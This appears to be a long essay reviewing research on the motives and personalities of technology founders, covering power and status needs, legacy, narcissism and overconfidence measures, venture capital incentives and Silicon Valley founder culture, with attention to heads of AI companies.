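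David Winter developed a scoring system that coders can also use on speeches and other texts. They count each time a character takes forceful action that affects others, tries to control or persuade someone, gives help that nobody asked for, or provokes a strong emotional reaction. They also count attempts to impress people and concern about fame or reputation. In a story about the captain, "he talked the merchant into changing his route" would count, but "he checked the weather" would not. Coders then usually adjust the total for the length of the text.

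This scoring system makes it harder to tell whether a writer wants power or status. Someone who writes constantly about reputation can get the same score as someone who writes constantly about giving orders.

Trained coders usually agree on how to score a given story. A person's scores are less stable, because the same person may write about power for one picture and something different for the next. Defenders of the method reply that people try not to repeat themselves. Winter and Abigail Stewart found in 1977 that people's scores were much more consistent on a second test if they were told not to worry about writing similar stories again.

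People's scores also correlate only weakly with their answers when researchers ask them directly whether they want power. McClelland and his followers take this as evidence that the stories reveal motives people don't know they have. It could also mean that the stories are a poor measure of wanting power, so it matters whether the scores predict what people do.

People who want power sometimes rise higher in organizations. McClelland and Richard Boyatzis scored stories that managers at the telephone company AT&T had written early in their careers. Among managers in non-technical jobs, those who combined a fairly high need for power with self-restraint and a low need for close relationships tended to have risen higher 8 and 16 years later. This pattern didn't predict success among managers with engineering responsibilities, who may be more like technology founders.

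Winter also scored American presidents' inaugural addresses for power imagery. Presidents with higher scores were more likely to take the country into war, and historians tended to rate them as greater. But presidents have speechwriters, and an address given during a crisis will naturally contain more about force and control. A founder's essays and letters to shareholders would have similar problems. We also can't tell from a high score whether someone would misuse power.

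### Power over others, or freedom from them

Power can also protect people from being controlled by others. A founder who holds most of the votes can tell the staff what to do and ignore investors, and might want this position for either reason.

In *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?* (2016), Joris Lammers, Janka Stoker, Floor Rink and Adam Galinsky tested whether people want power to influence others or to gain autonomy, meaning freedom from other people's influence. Across nine studies, they found that people's desire for power depended on how much autonomy they felt they had, and not on how much influence they had over others. Giving people autonomy reduced their desire for more power, while giving them influence did not.

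For example, an employee whose boss rejects all her ideas might apply for the boss's job because she wants to make her own decisions. If the company lets her run her own project without interference, she may lose interest in the promotion. Giving her three assistants would not help if the boss kept rejecting her ideas.

This fits the MIT graduates in Wasserman's review, who cared more about independence than financial gain. If founders mainly want autonomy, many should stop seeking power once they have secure control of a profitable company. Some seem to stop there, including owners who keep their firms small and refuse outside investment.

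A founder with larger plans depends on many more people. For example, a company that trains AI systems needs chips, electricity, capital and government permission, and a rival could make its products obsolete. A founder who wanted to depend on no one would have to control more and more of these things. To an outsider, this would look just like wanting to rule over others.

Lammers and colleagues' results show that a person can seek power without enjoying control over other people. But their participants were mostly dealing with much more ordinary kinds of dependence, so we can't conclude from the results that founders of giant companies want autonomy more than influence.

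### Living on after death

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed survivors of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, thought that people need to feel that part of them will continue after they die. He called this symbolic immortality. People can find it in their children, in religious belief, in the work and influence they leave behind, in nature, or in experiences so intense that time seems to disappear. A founder who wants to change history would rely mainly on work and influence.

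Jeff Greenberg, Sheldon Solomon and Tom Pyszczynski developed terror management theory in the 1980s from the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker. They argued that humans, unlike other animals, know they will die, and that this knowledge would terrify them if they had no way of managing it. People therefore commit themselves to a culture that will outlive them, and try to live up to its standards so that they feel like valuable members of something lasting. Many cultures honour great builders and inventors, so fame lets some people feel that they will not completely disappear.

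To test the theory, researchers usually ask some participants to write about their own death and others to write about something unpleasant but not fatal, such as dental pain. After a distracting task, they compare the two groups' attitudes. Greenberg and colleagues used this method in *Toward Understanding the Fame Game* (2010). People who had thought about death said they wanted fame more than the other group did, and were more interested in having a star named after them. In another experiment, people who had thought about death liked abstract art better if they thought a celebrity had made it.

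Interest in having a star named after oneself is especially useful evidence, because it brings a person no power and does nobody else any good. If thinking about death really increases that interest, then at least part of the wish for fame is a wish for one's name to last.

But the method is now in doubt. Many Labs 4, a project led by Richard Klein and published in 2022, tried to repeat a well-known terror management experiment from 1994. In the original, American students who had thought about death more strongly preferred a writer who praised the United States to one who criticised it. Seventeen laboratories repeated the experiment, some with advice from experts, including original authors, and others on their own. Neither version produced the effect.

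Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Pyszczynski replied that many of the laboratories had recruited fewer people than the project's published plan required. Among the laboratories that had met the requirement, they found the effect in those that had followed the expert advice. Julia Haaf and colleagues then reanalysed the data in many ways, including with the stricter rules for sample size, and most of their analyses still favoured no effect.

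Many Labs 4 didn't test the desire for fame, but Greenberg and colleagues' fame experiments depended on the same kind of brief reminder of death, so they need a large replication before they can count as strong evidence. Even if that replication clearly failed, Lifton's broader idea could still be right, because people may have a lifelong wish to leave something behind that a few minutes of writing doesn't change.

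### What executives do when a colleague dies

A real death is a much stronger reminder of mortality than a writing exercise. *That Could Have Been Me* (2020), by Guoli Chen, Craig Crossland and Sterling Huang, compared American companies where a board member had died with similar companies where no director had died. Companies whose chief executive had lost a fellow director then did more for society and the environment, as measured by standard ratings of corporate social responsibility. The increase was larger where the death was likely to have affected the chief executive more.

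Chief executives can't choose when a colleague will die, so this study comes closer to an experiment than most research on people at the top. But thoughts of death may not have caused the change, because a death also alters the board, and the director's replacement may have favoured different policies. The ratings also don't show whether the chief executives wanted to help people or to be remembered for helping them.

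People usually give less to others who will benefit later than to those who will benefit now. In *It's Only a Matter of Time* (2012), Kimberly Wade-Benzoni and colleagues found that this reversed after people had thought about death. Their explanation is that thinking about death makes people want a lasting impact, which they can have by helping future people. These experiments also used brief reminders of death, so the doubts about Many Labs 4 apply to them too.

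In *How Will I Be Remembered?* (2015), Lisa Zaval, Ezra Markowitz and Elke Weber asked people, without mentioning death, to write a short essay about what they wanted future generations to remember them for. Those who wrote the essay pledged more of a possible bonus payment to an environmental charity than those who didn't. This suggests that thinking about a legacy can make people more generous, at least when giving costs little and they are offered the chance to do it.

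A founder with a strong legacy motive might therefore give money away, fund research or take more care over risks to later generations. The same founder might also insist on being the one to build AGI. None of these experiments made people choose between a good future and their own place in it.

### Would anything be enough?

Secure control of a company that didn't depend too heavily on others could, in principle, satisfy a founder who wanted only autonomy. A founder who wanted a lasting effect might be content once a cure was in use or an institution could run without them. The desire to be remembered is harder to satisfy, because founders can't know whether people will remember them after they die.

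Someone with a high need for power would probably keep looking for new ways to affect people. But McClelland described this as a need for impact, which a person might meet by teaching or running a charity instead of building ever larger companies.

The desire for status is the clearest reason to expect that a founder will never be satisfied. Rank depends on what others do, so a founder who stands still can be overtaken. If having status also makes people value it more, each success would raise the founder's standing and make losing it matter more to them. Even coming first would not end the pursuit, since a new rival could always appear.

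Striving in this way may not make people happy. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018) found that people who felt they had high status tended to have better psychological health, but that wanting high status was not linked to better health. However, they compared different people at one time, and unhappy people may want more status because they feel they lack it.

Almost none of this evidence comes from founders. Most comes from students and people who answer online surveys for a dollar or two. The AT&T managers and the chief executives who lost a colleague are more like founders, but most of them ran companies that somebody else had started. Founders of the largest technology companies are few and unusual, so their motives could be much stronger than those of ordinary people or combined differently.

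The explanations can still help outsiders decide what to look for. A founder who gives up some voting control to raise money for a larger project probably wants something more than autonomy. If the founder would also be unhappy to see a rival do the project equally well, rank or legacy becomes a more likely motive.

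## Are founders more narcissistic or overconfident than other people?

Founders who run large public companies seem to be more overconfident than executives hired to run similar ones. It is much less clear whether founders are more narcissistic, partly because famous founders rarely agree to fill in personality questionnaires. Researchers have to rely on public material such as tweets, photographs and pay records.

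### Personality from tweets

Two large studies from 2023 estimated founders' personalities from Twitter. Both used the Big Five, the standard set of broad traits in personality research: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

Software can estimate people's personality-test scores from what they write online. It first learns which words tend to go with which scores by analyzing people who have both taken a test and written a lot online. Freiberg and Matz (2023), in *Founder personality and entrepreneurial outcomes*, studied 10,541 pairs of founders and start-ups. According to Columbia Business School, they trained their software on 65,598 Facebook users and applied it to tweets from the two years before each founder started the company. Using these earlier tweets helps because success might change how a founder writes.

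*The impact of founder personalities on startup success* (McCarthy, Gong and colleagues, 2023) used a commercial service from IBM to estimate the personalities of 32,732 founders from their tweets. The paper reports an average error of up to 12.7%, so a founder who would score 50 out of 100 on a questionnaire could easily come out as 38 or 62.

Averaging thousands of people mostly cancels out random errors, but it doesn't help if founders as a group write in a way that misleads the software. Many founders use Twitter to promote their companies, so even a modest founder may sound boastful there. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that people may present a biased picture of themselves on social media.

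McCarthy and colleagues compared 4,400 founders who had raised more than $100,000 with 6,685 employees. The founders stood out most for adventurousness, meaning a taste for variety and starting new things. They were also less modest and more energetic. Software correctly identified 77% of the founders and 88% of the employees from their personality scores alone.

The employees, however, came from the 112 occupations with the fewest founders, such as cashier and detective. Founders would probably look less unusual beside engineers or sales managers.

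Low modesty is the result closest to narcissism, but a person can enjoy being the centre of attention without feeling entitled to special treatment. McCarthy and colleagues also found no single founder personality, and sorted founders into six types. One type, "operators", stood out for orderliness and humility.

Freiberg and Matz found that founders who scored one standard deviation higher on openness or agreeableness were about 5% more likely to raise a first round of funding, but did no better afterwards. More neurotic founders raised about $90,000 less in that round and were 16% less likely to reach an exit. More conscientious founders raised about $170,000 more, but were 15% less likely to exit. Extraversion made no significant difference.

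These effects are modest. If a typical founder had a 20% chance of an exit, a 16% reduction would lower it to about 17%. Some of the effects may also reflect what investors like rather than what makes a company succeed, and Columbia Business School notes that investors' preferences help determine which personalities succeed. But the result for agreeableness is some evidence against the idea that investors mainly back narcissists, since narcissistic people tend to be disagreeable.

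### Founders and overconfidence

Overconfident people overestimate their abilities, judgement or prospects, and underestimate risk. Overconfidence differs from narcissism because a person can misjudge the odds without wanting admiration.

*Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?* (Lee, Hwang and Chen, 2017) cites two earlier surveys, of 219 and 108 people, in which founders of young companies were more confident than hired managers. Founders of large companies might be different, because boards may replace those who never learn to act like professional managers. Lee and colleagues therefore studied the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and smaller American public companies, from 2008 to 2012.

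Founders showed more signs of overconfidence than hired chief executives on four measures. They used fewer negative words in their tweets and sounded more optimistic in conference calls with investors. Their companies more often issued earnings forecasts that turned out to be too high. They also used their stock options as if they thought their shares were undervalued.

An option lets an executive buy shares at a fixed price. Once the shares trade well above that price, an executive whose wealth depends on the company has good reason to use the option and sell some shares. Someone who waits probably expects the price to rise further, though a founder might also wait for other reasons, such as being rich enough to bear the risk.

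Cheerful language is even weaker evidence, because a founder may use it to sell the company. The forecasts are more convincing because anyone can compare them with what the company later earned. Lee and colleagues found that investors seemed unaware of the bias and so apparently did not discount what founders told them.

*Executive Personality, Capability Cues, and Risk Taking*, by Chatterjee and Hambrick (2011), argues against calling single business decisions "overconfident". We can call someone overconfident about a coin toss because we know the odds, but nobody knows the odds that a particular takeover will succeed. A long record of forecasts largely avoids this problem, since bad luck alone should not make someone's forecasts miss in the same direction year after year.

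Success may have produced some of this confidence. Most founders get nothing when their company ends, so those who still run a large one have succeeded at something very unlikely. Many people would trust their own judgement more after that.

Overconfidence may also lead founders to take more risks with their companies. *Does Founder CEO Status Affect Firm Risk Taking?* found, in a large survey of Chinese chief executives, that founders took more risks than hired executives. The paper attributes this to overconfidence, but founders might also have more freedom to take risks.

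### Narcissism in the annual report

Chief executives rarely answer questions about their personalities, so Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick looked for signs of narcissism in company documents. In *It's All about Me* (2007), they studied 111 chief executives of American computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004.

Chatterjee and Hambrick's first indicator of narcissism was the chief executive's photograph in the annual report. A chief executive got the highest score for appearing alone in a picture that filled more than half a page, and the lowest for not appearing. The other indicators were how often press releases named the chief executive, how often the chief executive said "I" or "me" in interviews, and how much more the chief executive earned than the company's second-highest-paid executive. The researchers compared cash and other pay separately, and combined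 all the indicators into an index.

In *It's all about me*, companies whose chief executives scored higher on narcissism changed strategy more and made more and larger acquisitions. Their results were more extreme and fluctuated more from year to year, but on average they performed no better or worse than other companies.

In the 2011 study, Chatterjee and Hambrick asked what encourages narcissistic chief executives to take risks. They followed 152 chief executives in the same industries and measured spending on acquisitions, research and equipment. Most spent more after a good year and less after a bad one. Those with high narcissism scores reacted less to their company's results and more to praise in the press, although winning awards made no clear difference. The researchers found a similar pattern in what 131 companies paid for acquisitions.

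This study also contains the most direct evidence on whether founders are more narcissistic than other chief executives. Chatterjee and Hambrick found that being a founder did not predict a higher score on their index. Of 11 possible predictors, only being hired from outside the company predicted one.

But the index may underestimate founders' narcissism. A founder who owns a fifth of a company can get richer from a rising share price without taking a large salary, and so would score low on the pay indicators. The researchers also did not compare chief executives with the general public, so founders and hired executives could both be more narcissistic than most people.

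### Do these signs measure narcissism?

Chatterjee and Hambrick tested their index in two ways. Chief executives who moved to another company kept similar scores, while successive chief executives of the same company often had very different ones, so the index seems to measure something about the person. The researchers also asked experienced stock analysts to rate the narcissism of about 40 of the chief executives, and these ratings correlated strongly with the index (0.82).

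But the analysts mostly knew these people through their public behaviour. If they thought someone was narcissistic because that person appeared so often in the company's press releases, their ratings would match the index even if both were wrong.

One of the original indicators of narcissism, the use of words such as "I" and "my", has failed. *Narcissism and the use of personal pronouns revisited* (Carey, Brucks and colleagues, 2015) compared 4,811 people's use of these words with their narcissism scores, using five measures of narcissism in two languages, and found a correlation close to zero. *Notes from the Underground* (Holtzman, Klibert and colleagues) found that these words are instead associated with rumination, or dwelling on one's troubles, and with vulnerable narcissism, an insecure and easily wounded form. Chatterjee and Hambrick had already dropped pronouns in 2011 because pronoun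 use no longer matched the other indicators. By then, chief executives' interviews had become more scripted.

The remaining indicators have problems too. Researchers asked 601 people to imagine running a large company, choose a photograph for its annual report, set their own pay and decide whom to quote in press releases. Their scores on a version of the index had a correlation of only 0.26 with their scores on the standard narcissism questionnaire, so narcissism accounted for about 7% of the differences in index scores. Among 97 German managing directors and chief executives, the correlation was 0.15, too small to distinguish from chance.

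The 601 people also chose to appear more prominently after a good financial year than after a bad one. If real chief executives do the same, a company's success could make its leader look narcissistic. But the German managers did the reverse, and choosing a photograph for an imaginary company is not much like running a real one.

The parts of an index should also be consistent with one another. A review of 43 studies that used this approach found that only six, covering about 5% of the chief executives, reported acceptable consistency.

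Cragun, Olsen and Wright, in *Making CEO Narcissism Research Great*, found five ways of measuring narcissism in chief executives, and the choice of measure affects the results. Across 124 studies from 2007 to 2025, companies tended to do no better, or slightly worse, when their chief executives described themselves as more narcissistic. Companies tended to do slightly better when other people rated the chief executive as more narcissistic. Studies that measured narcissism using photographs, pay or signature size gave mixed results.

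Pavlína Honsová, a psychologist who co-wrote a recent meta-analysis, also blames unreliable measures for much of the disagreement, according to VSE's *Is a narcissistic boss an asset or a liability for a company*. Chatterjee and Hambrick's results may still be right about chief executives who like to be prominent, but they are weaker evidence about narcissism.

### Lawsuits and presidents

Ratings by people who know a leader well may be a better measure of narcissism than signs taken from documents. Charles O'Reilly, Bernadette Doerr and Jennifer Chatman used employees' ratings of their chief executives in *See You in Court* (2018). Among 32 companies, those with more narcissistic chief executives were involved in more and longer lawsuits.

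O'Reilly and colleagues then ran experiments to find out why. They asked participants whether to settle a lawsuit, and found that more narcissistic people paid less attention to the objective chance of losing and were less willing to take expert advice. This matters for trust because a leader who won't listen to experts is dangerous in any field where mistakes do serious harm. But the company study covered only 32 companies, and being sued is not the same as breaking the law.

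In *The Double-Edged Sword of Grandiose Narcissism* (2013), Ashley Watts, Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues studied the 42 American presidents up to George W. Bush. Biographers and other experts on each president had rated his personality. The researchers compared these ratings with historians' rankings of the presidents and with events such as election results.

U.S. presidents with more grandiose narcissism ranked higher for overall greatness. They were better at persuading the public and managing crises, and more likely to win the popular vote, but they were also more likely to face impeachment resolutions in Congress and to behave unethically. Vulnerable narcissism was not associated with higher greatness rankings.

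Presidents as a group also scored higher on grandiose narcissism than the general population. This fits *Narcissism and Leadership* (2015), in which Grijalva, Harms and colleagues combined earlier research and found that narcissistic people were more likely to become leaders, mainly because they were more extraverted. They were no more effective than others once they led.

A biographer who knows that a president won a war or caused a scandal may remember him as more narcissistic than he was, which would make narcissism seem to predict both. Findings about presidents also may not apply to founders, who can put themselves in charge without winning an election.

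### Productive narcissists

Some writers think a degree of narcissism helps people do great things. The psychoanalyst Michael Maccoby, who advised executives, made this case in a *Harvard Business Review* article, *Narcissistic Leaders* (2000), and later in a book. He argued that "productive narcissists" can imagine a very different future and persuade others to help build it, and that these strengths matter most when an industry is changing quickly. Someone who needs everyone's approval, or who wants to keep an existing system running smoothly, is less likely to attempt this.

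Maccoby warned that these leaders listen badly, react angrily to criticism, lack empathy and compete relentlessly, and that success can make them worse because they feel freer to ignore advice. He recommended that they find a trusted deputy who could keep them in touch with reality.

The presidents study and research on innovation give his argument some support. *The Double-Edged Sword of CEO Narcissism* (Kraft, 2022) proposes that narcissistic chief executives may help their companies by making them more innovative. That would also explain why boldness might be more useful to a company inventing a new product than to one running a railway.

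However, Maccoby drew heavily on leaders who were already successful. Narcissists whose companies failed early seldom appear in business magazines or hire famous consultants.

Suppose there are 1,000 bold founders, each with a 2% chance of making $1 billion, and 1,000 cautious founders, each with a 40% chance of making $50 million. The rest make nothing. Both groups average $20 million per founder, but about 20 bold founders become billionaires and no cautious ones do. Someone who studied only billionaires would correctly conclude that great success requires boldness in this example, but might then recommend boldness to everyone because the study left out the roughly 980 bold founders who made nothing.

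Chatterjee and Hambrick's findings look like this example, since companies whose chief executives scored high on their narcissism index had more extreme results but the same average. If the index does measure narcissism, we should expect many narcissists among the most famous founders even if narcissism doesn't make anyone a better founder.

More careful research can have the same problem. *Development and validation of a domain-specific scale of founder characteristics* describes a questionnaire based partly on founders' own stories. Successful founders scored between 0.83 and 1.77 standard deviations higher on it than corporate managers and aspiring entrepreneurs, a very large difference. But they answered after they had succeeded, and success may have changed how they saw themselves. The comparison also included no failed founders, who might have scored just as high.

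### From founders in general to one founder

Even a real difference between groups is weak evidence about any one member. *Development and validation of a domain-specific scale of founder characteristics* gives 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations as the typical size of the link between broad personality traits and business outcomes. Suppose founders were half a standard deviation more narcissistic than other people, at the top of that range. If scores in both groups followed a bell curve, about 31% of founders would still be less narcissistic than the average non-founder. A randomly chosen founder would be more narcissistic than a randomly chosen non-founder only 64% of the time.

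Predicting what someone will do from their personality is just as risky. Paul McCarthy told UNSW that about 8% of people worldwide may have traits that could make them successful founders (*Founder personality could predict start-up success*, 2023). That would be more than 600 million people, most of whom will never start a technology company.

Any claim about a named founder needs good evidence about that person. Psychiatrists have had a rule on this since 1973. In 1964 the American magazine *Fact* asked more than 12,000 psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for office. Of the 2,417 who replied, 1,189 said he was not, and some offered diagnoses of a man they had never met. Goldwater sued the magazine for libel and won.

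The American Psychiatric Association later declared it unethical for its members to give a professional opinion on a public figure without examining that person and getting their permission to speak. Psychiatrists call this the Goldwater rule. They may still explain narcissism in general terms.

Some psychologists think the rule rests on a mistake. Lilienfeld, Joshua Miller and Donald Lynam argued in 2018 that interviews are not always the best way to judge personality, because people can hide their faults for an hour, and that friends, colleagues and a long public record may reveal more. Lilienfeld and Miller had worked on the presidents study, which relied on this kind of evidence.

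Lilienfeld and colleagues have a point about personality traits, but their argument doesn't make it easy to diagnose a founder. For a diagnosis of narcissistic personality disorder, the traits must cause the person significant distress or seriously impair their life, and outsiders can seldom tell whether they do. The argument also depends on having several well-informed and reasonably impartial witnesses. Such witnesses are hard to find for the heads of AI companies, since current employees' wealth may depend on the company.

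Outsiders can notice the conduct that makes narcissism and overconfidence dangerous without diagnosing the founder. They can compare the founder's past forecasts with what happened, and check whether the founder changed course after bad results or only after bad publicity. They can also ask whether experts inside the company could change the founder's mind.

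## How do investors and Silicon Valley culture reward this ambition?

What a founder wants depends on the people around them as well as on their personality. People give status for whatever they admire, so someone who wants status has to find out what that is. The same desire for status might lead a competitive young woman to aim for a scientific prize if she studies physics, a seat in parliament if all her friends work in politics, or a company worth billions if she moves to Silicon Valley.

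Investors can also change who becomes a founder without changing what anyone wants. Suppose 1,000 people want to start technology companies, of whom 200 say they will transform the world and 800 have modest plans. If investors back 50% of the first group and 5% of the second, they will fund 100 people with grand plans and 40 with modest ones. People with grand plans would then be 20% of the applicants but 71% of the funded founders. If the rejected applicants notice this, some will start saying that they will transform the world too, and a few may come to believe it.

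### Why venture capitalists like grand plans

Venture capitalists have good reason to generally favor ambitious founders, because a few companies produce most of their returns. Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and was the first outside investor in Facebook, writes in *Zero to One* (2014) that the best investment in a successful fund earns at least as much as all the others combined. He concludes that a fund should back only companies that could each pay back the whole fund.

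A fund might put $10 million into each of ten companies. If six return nothing, three return $15 million each and one returns $300 million, the fund turns $100 million into $345 million. Avoiding two of the failures would have saved the fund $20 million. Turning down the winner would have meant missing a $290 million profit and losing half of the money invested in the other nine.

Suppose the partners are choosing their next company. One founder plans accounting software for dentists and has an 80% chance of returning $20 million. Another wants to replace the world's banks and has a 5% chance of returning $600 million. A company that fails returns nothing. The average return is $16 million from the first company and $30 million from the second, so the partners should prefer the second even though it will probably fail. If companies like the second succeed or fail independently, a fund with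 ten of them has about a 60% chance of losing everything, but a fund with 100 has less than a 1% chance.

Venture capitalists need investments that could pay off hugely. A founder's grand claims are only a rough sign of that potential, but a founder who openly aims to serve only the dentists of one city has ruled it out. Founders therefore have an incentive to describe the largest version of their plan that investors will believe, and agreeable founders can do this as easily as narcissistic ones.

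Large claims can also help sell shares to the public. According to *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026), SpaceX's pitch to investors relied heavily on the claim that AGI or superintelligence is close. The share sale in June 2026 briefly made Musk the world's first trillionaire. Maréchal considers the claim hype, but she describes AGI as sentient, omniscient and omnipotent, which is far more than OpenAI's definition requires. SpaceX also has rockets and satellites, so its share price doesn't show how much investors paid for the promise of AGI.

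Investors can lose only the money they put in, but a failed company can do much more harm to other people. Elizabeth Holmes raised hundreds of millions of dollars for Theranos by promising to run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. A jury convicted her in 2022 of defrauding investors, but patients had also received unreliable results. A fund that considers only its own returns will give too little weight to risks like these.

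### Missionary founders

In *Darwinians, Communitarians, and Missionaries* (2011), Fauchart and Gruber studied how 49 founders of sports-equipment companies saw themselves. They identified three pure types, though some founders were a mixture. Gruber explains in the Academy of Management's *More Than Money* that "Darwinians" seek financial return, "communitarians" want to support a community that supports them, and "missionaries" want to help society at large.

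Three people could start surfboard companies for these reasons. The Darwinian would look for the most profitable customers and watch the competition. The communitarian, a keen surfer, would make the board she and her friends had always wanted. The missionary might want to prove that a company can make good boards without toxic materials, and would be delighted if every rival copied the method.

Fauchart and Gruber found that founders' identities shaped the main decisions they made while setting up their firms, so a company may keep some of its founder's character after the founder leaves. But they studied 49 makers of sports equipment, and their findings don't show how common missionaries are in AI. AI founders also have more to gain from sounding like missionaries. One who talks like a missionary but can't bear to see a rival succeed would be closer to the Darwinian.

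Investors may not always prefer missionaries. Keppler suggests in *Different Entrepreneurial Personality Types Bring Different Strengths* that Darwinians, who care most about cash, can seem the obvious choice. A missionary may offer a larger vision but might also refuse a profitable sale that would end the mission.

### Founder worship

In *Economy and Society* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber wrote that people may obey a king out of tradition, an official because the rules give that official the right to issue orders, or someone they believe to be extraordinary, such as a prophet or a war hero. He called this last kind of authority charismatic. It depends on what the followers believe, so the leader has to keep proving to them that he or she is extraordinary. A prophet must work miracles and a warlord must win battles, and if they fail for long enough, their followers will leave.

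A hired chief executive's authority comes mostly from his position, so he can survive an ordinary year. But if a founder's engineers work every weekend because they think he can see the future, an ordinary year might make them doubt it. He may have to keep announcing greater goals even if he would be content to stop. Some of what looks like an endless appetite for glory could therefore be what he must do to keep his followers.

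Weber thought charismatic authority seldom lasts in its pure form, because followers eventually want salaries and predictable rules. Founders whose shares carry extra votes can delay part of this change, since they stay legally in charge even if their staff stop believing in them.

Thiel devotes a chapter of *Zero to One* to founders. He argues that they often combine opposite extremes, such as being both insiders and outsiders, and that they and their admirers exaggerate these traits. He compares them to ancient kings whom people worshipped and then sacrificed when things went wrong. Even so, he wants companies to tolerate strange founders, because he thinks a unique leader can inspire loyalty and plan decades ahead, which an impersonal bureaucracy can't. His main example is Steve Jobs, who returned to Apple in 1997 and rebuilt it. Thiel also warns founders not to believe their own myth,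 though he mostly worries about what this would do to them and their companies.

Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, gave founders more practical encouragement. In *Founder Mode* (2024), he describes a talk by Brian Chesky, a co-founder of Airbnb. Advisers had told Chesky to hire good people and give them room to do their jobs. Chesky followed the advice, and the results were disastrous. He then studied how Steve Jobs had run Apple. Other successful founders at the event said the same advice had harmed their companies too.

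Graham concludes that there are two ways to run a company. In "manager mode", a chief executive tells senior staff what to do and lets them decide how. In "founder mode", the founder deals directly with people at every level. Jobs, for example, held an annual retreat for the 100 people he considered most important at Apple, who were not the 100 most senior.

*Why Paul Graham's 'founder mode' became a rallying cry* (Garfinkle, 2024) describes nonstop discussion of the phrase "founder mode" in the technology industry over a holiday weekend. Some founders disagreed with Graham. Tristan Handy, who runs the software company dbt Labs and calls himself a fairly typical founder who dislikes hierarchy, objected that Graham had offered a false choice between two ways of running a company (*'Founder mode' is missing a key to growth*, 2024).

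Graham's evidence comes mainly from some of the most successful founders Y Combinator has funded. Founders who interfered in everything and ruined their companies would not have been in that group. He admits that nobody yet knows exactly what founder mode consists of, and predicts that founders who can't delegate will use it as an excuse.

Graham's advice about disagreement is riskier. He says people should normally assume they are wrong when everyone around them disagrees, but that founders being told how to run their companies are a rare exception. He may be right about management, where much of the damage from a mistake falls on the founder. But if a founder applied the same rule to the safety of an AI system, the staff best able to spot an error would have little chance of correcting it.

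### What the technology elite believe

For *A class for itself?* (2021), Brockmann, Drews and Torpey tried to interview the 100 richest people in technology on *Forbes*'s 2017 list, but only one agreed. They instead compared 49,790 tweets from the 30 who had verified English-language Twitter accounts with the same number from randomly chosen American users. Words about merit appeared in 4,633 of the rich group's tweets and 2,267 of the other users' tweets. The rich group also used about twice as many words about achievement.

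Brockmann and colleagues conclude that the technology elite believe unusually strongly in merit, the idea that people should rise through talent and effort. But their list of merit words includes "value", "edge" and anything beginning with "great", which was one of the two words these billionaires used most, so a tweet such as "Great to see everyone at our new office" would count as being about merit. The list of achievement words is standard, but people who run companies naturally write more about work than other people. The researchers report that the technology group's tweets also differed from those of other very rich people, which is a fairer comparison.

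Brockmann and colleagues also examined the websites of 60 charitable foundations and letters by 17 technology billionaires who had signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away at least half of one's wealth. They interpret this material inconsistently. In their summary, they write that the technology elite often promise to make the world a better place but are no different from other very rich people in this respect. Later they describe the technology group's vision as more expansive and positive. Either way, very rich people in many industries talk about improving the world, so such talk reveals little about a particular founder.

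*Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2019) surveyed founders and chief executives of technology companies about their politics in February 2017. Of those contacted, 691 (16%) responded, and the paper analysed the 603 who lived in the United States or were US citizens. It also surveyed 1,152 political donors, 1,636 members of the public and, later, some Stanford students.

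About 75% of the technology entrepreneurs had supported Hillary Clinton for president in 2016, and 82% supported universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes. But 82% also thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 74% wanted labour unions to have less influence. When the researchers asked the entrepreneurs to choose among four combinations of policies, most wanted the government to tax the wealthy to fund social programmes but not to regulate business tightly.

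| Group | Share who chose taxing the wealthy without tight regulation |
|---|---|
| Technology entrepreneurs | 60% |
| Stanford computer science students | 57% |
| Stanford biology students | 39% |
| Democrats in the general public | 36% |
| Democratic donors | 35% |
| Millionaires in the general public | 30% |
| Republican donors | 21% |

Self-interest does not fully explain these views. Broockman and colleagues asked half of each group whether it was fair for Uber to raise prices when demand was high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays. Among technology entrepreneurs, 93% thought Uber's price increases were fair and 96% thought the florists' were, although they had nothing to gain from expensive flowers. Most members of the public thought the florists' increases were unfair.

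The computer science students held views similar to the entrepreneurs' before they had run a company, so Silicon Valley seems partly to attract people who already distrust regulation. It may also change them, since the students agreed with other Democrats rather than with the entrepreneurs on labour unions, perhaps because they had never managed anyone.

People who will accept higher taxes but oppose rules about how they run their companies may care more about freedom to act than about money, or they may believe that regulation does more harm than good. Most of those surveyed were far less powerful than the heads of the largest companies, and much has changed since 2017. Schwarz (2025) writes in *Conjuring the End* that the American technology elite openly embraced its growing power after Donald Trump's re-election.

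### When wealth looks like wisdom

The economist Daron Acemoglu thinks Americans too readily assume that the rich are wise. In *Escaping the New Gilded Age*, published by Project Syndicate, he argues that wealth has become a source of status, and that status brings "persuasion power", the ability to get others to accept one's views. If status depends on wealth rather than skill, people may take a hedge fund billionaire's opinions seriously even on carpentry.

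Wealth also depends heavily on timing. Acemoglu points out that the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain had about $10 million when he died in 1999, while LeBron James has about $1.2 billion. The gap in their wealth is far larger than any gap in their skill because James plays at a time when television and digital media reach far more people, teams pay stars more and taxes are lower.

Acemoglu thinks someone with $500 million still wants a billion because "billionaire" is a higher rank. He also thinks status can make people reckless. His example is Ferdinand de Lesseps, whose success with the Suez Canal gave him the prestige to lead a disastrous project in Panama.

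Acemoglu offers examples rather than data. Millions of people follow billionaires on X, the social network Musk owns, but some may do so for entertainment or to argue. Acemoglu's point also needs adjusting for the heads of AI companies, several of whom know a great deal about AI. The danger is that people will treat their technical skill as expertise in how a society should govern AI or share its gains.

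### The fear of being replaced

Even a founder with money and a reputation may feel insecure. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, makes this argument in *How the new era of CEO supervillains are trapped* (2026), a blog post prompted by *Careless People*, Sarah Wynn-Williams's memoir of working at Facebook. (Its parent company, Meta, has called the book's accusations against its executives false.)

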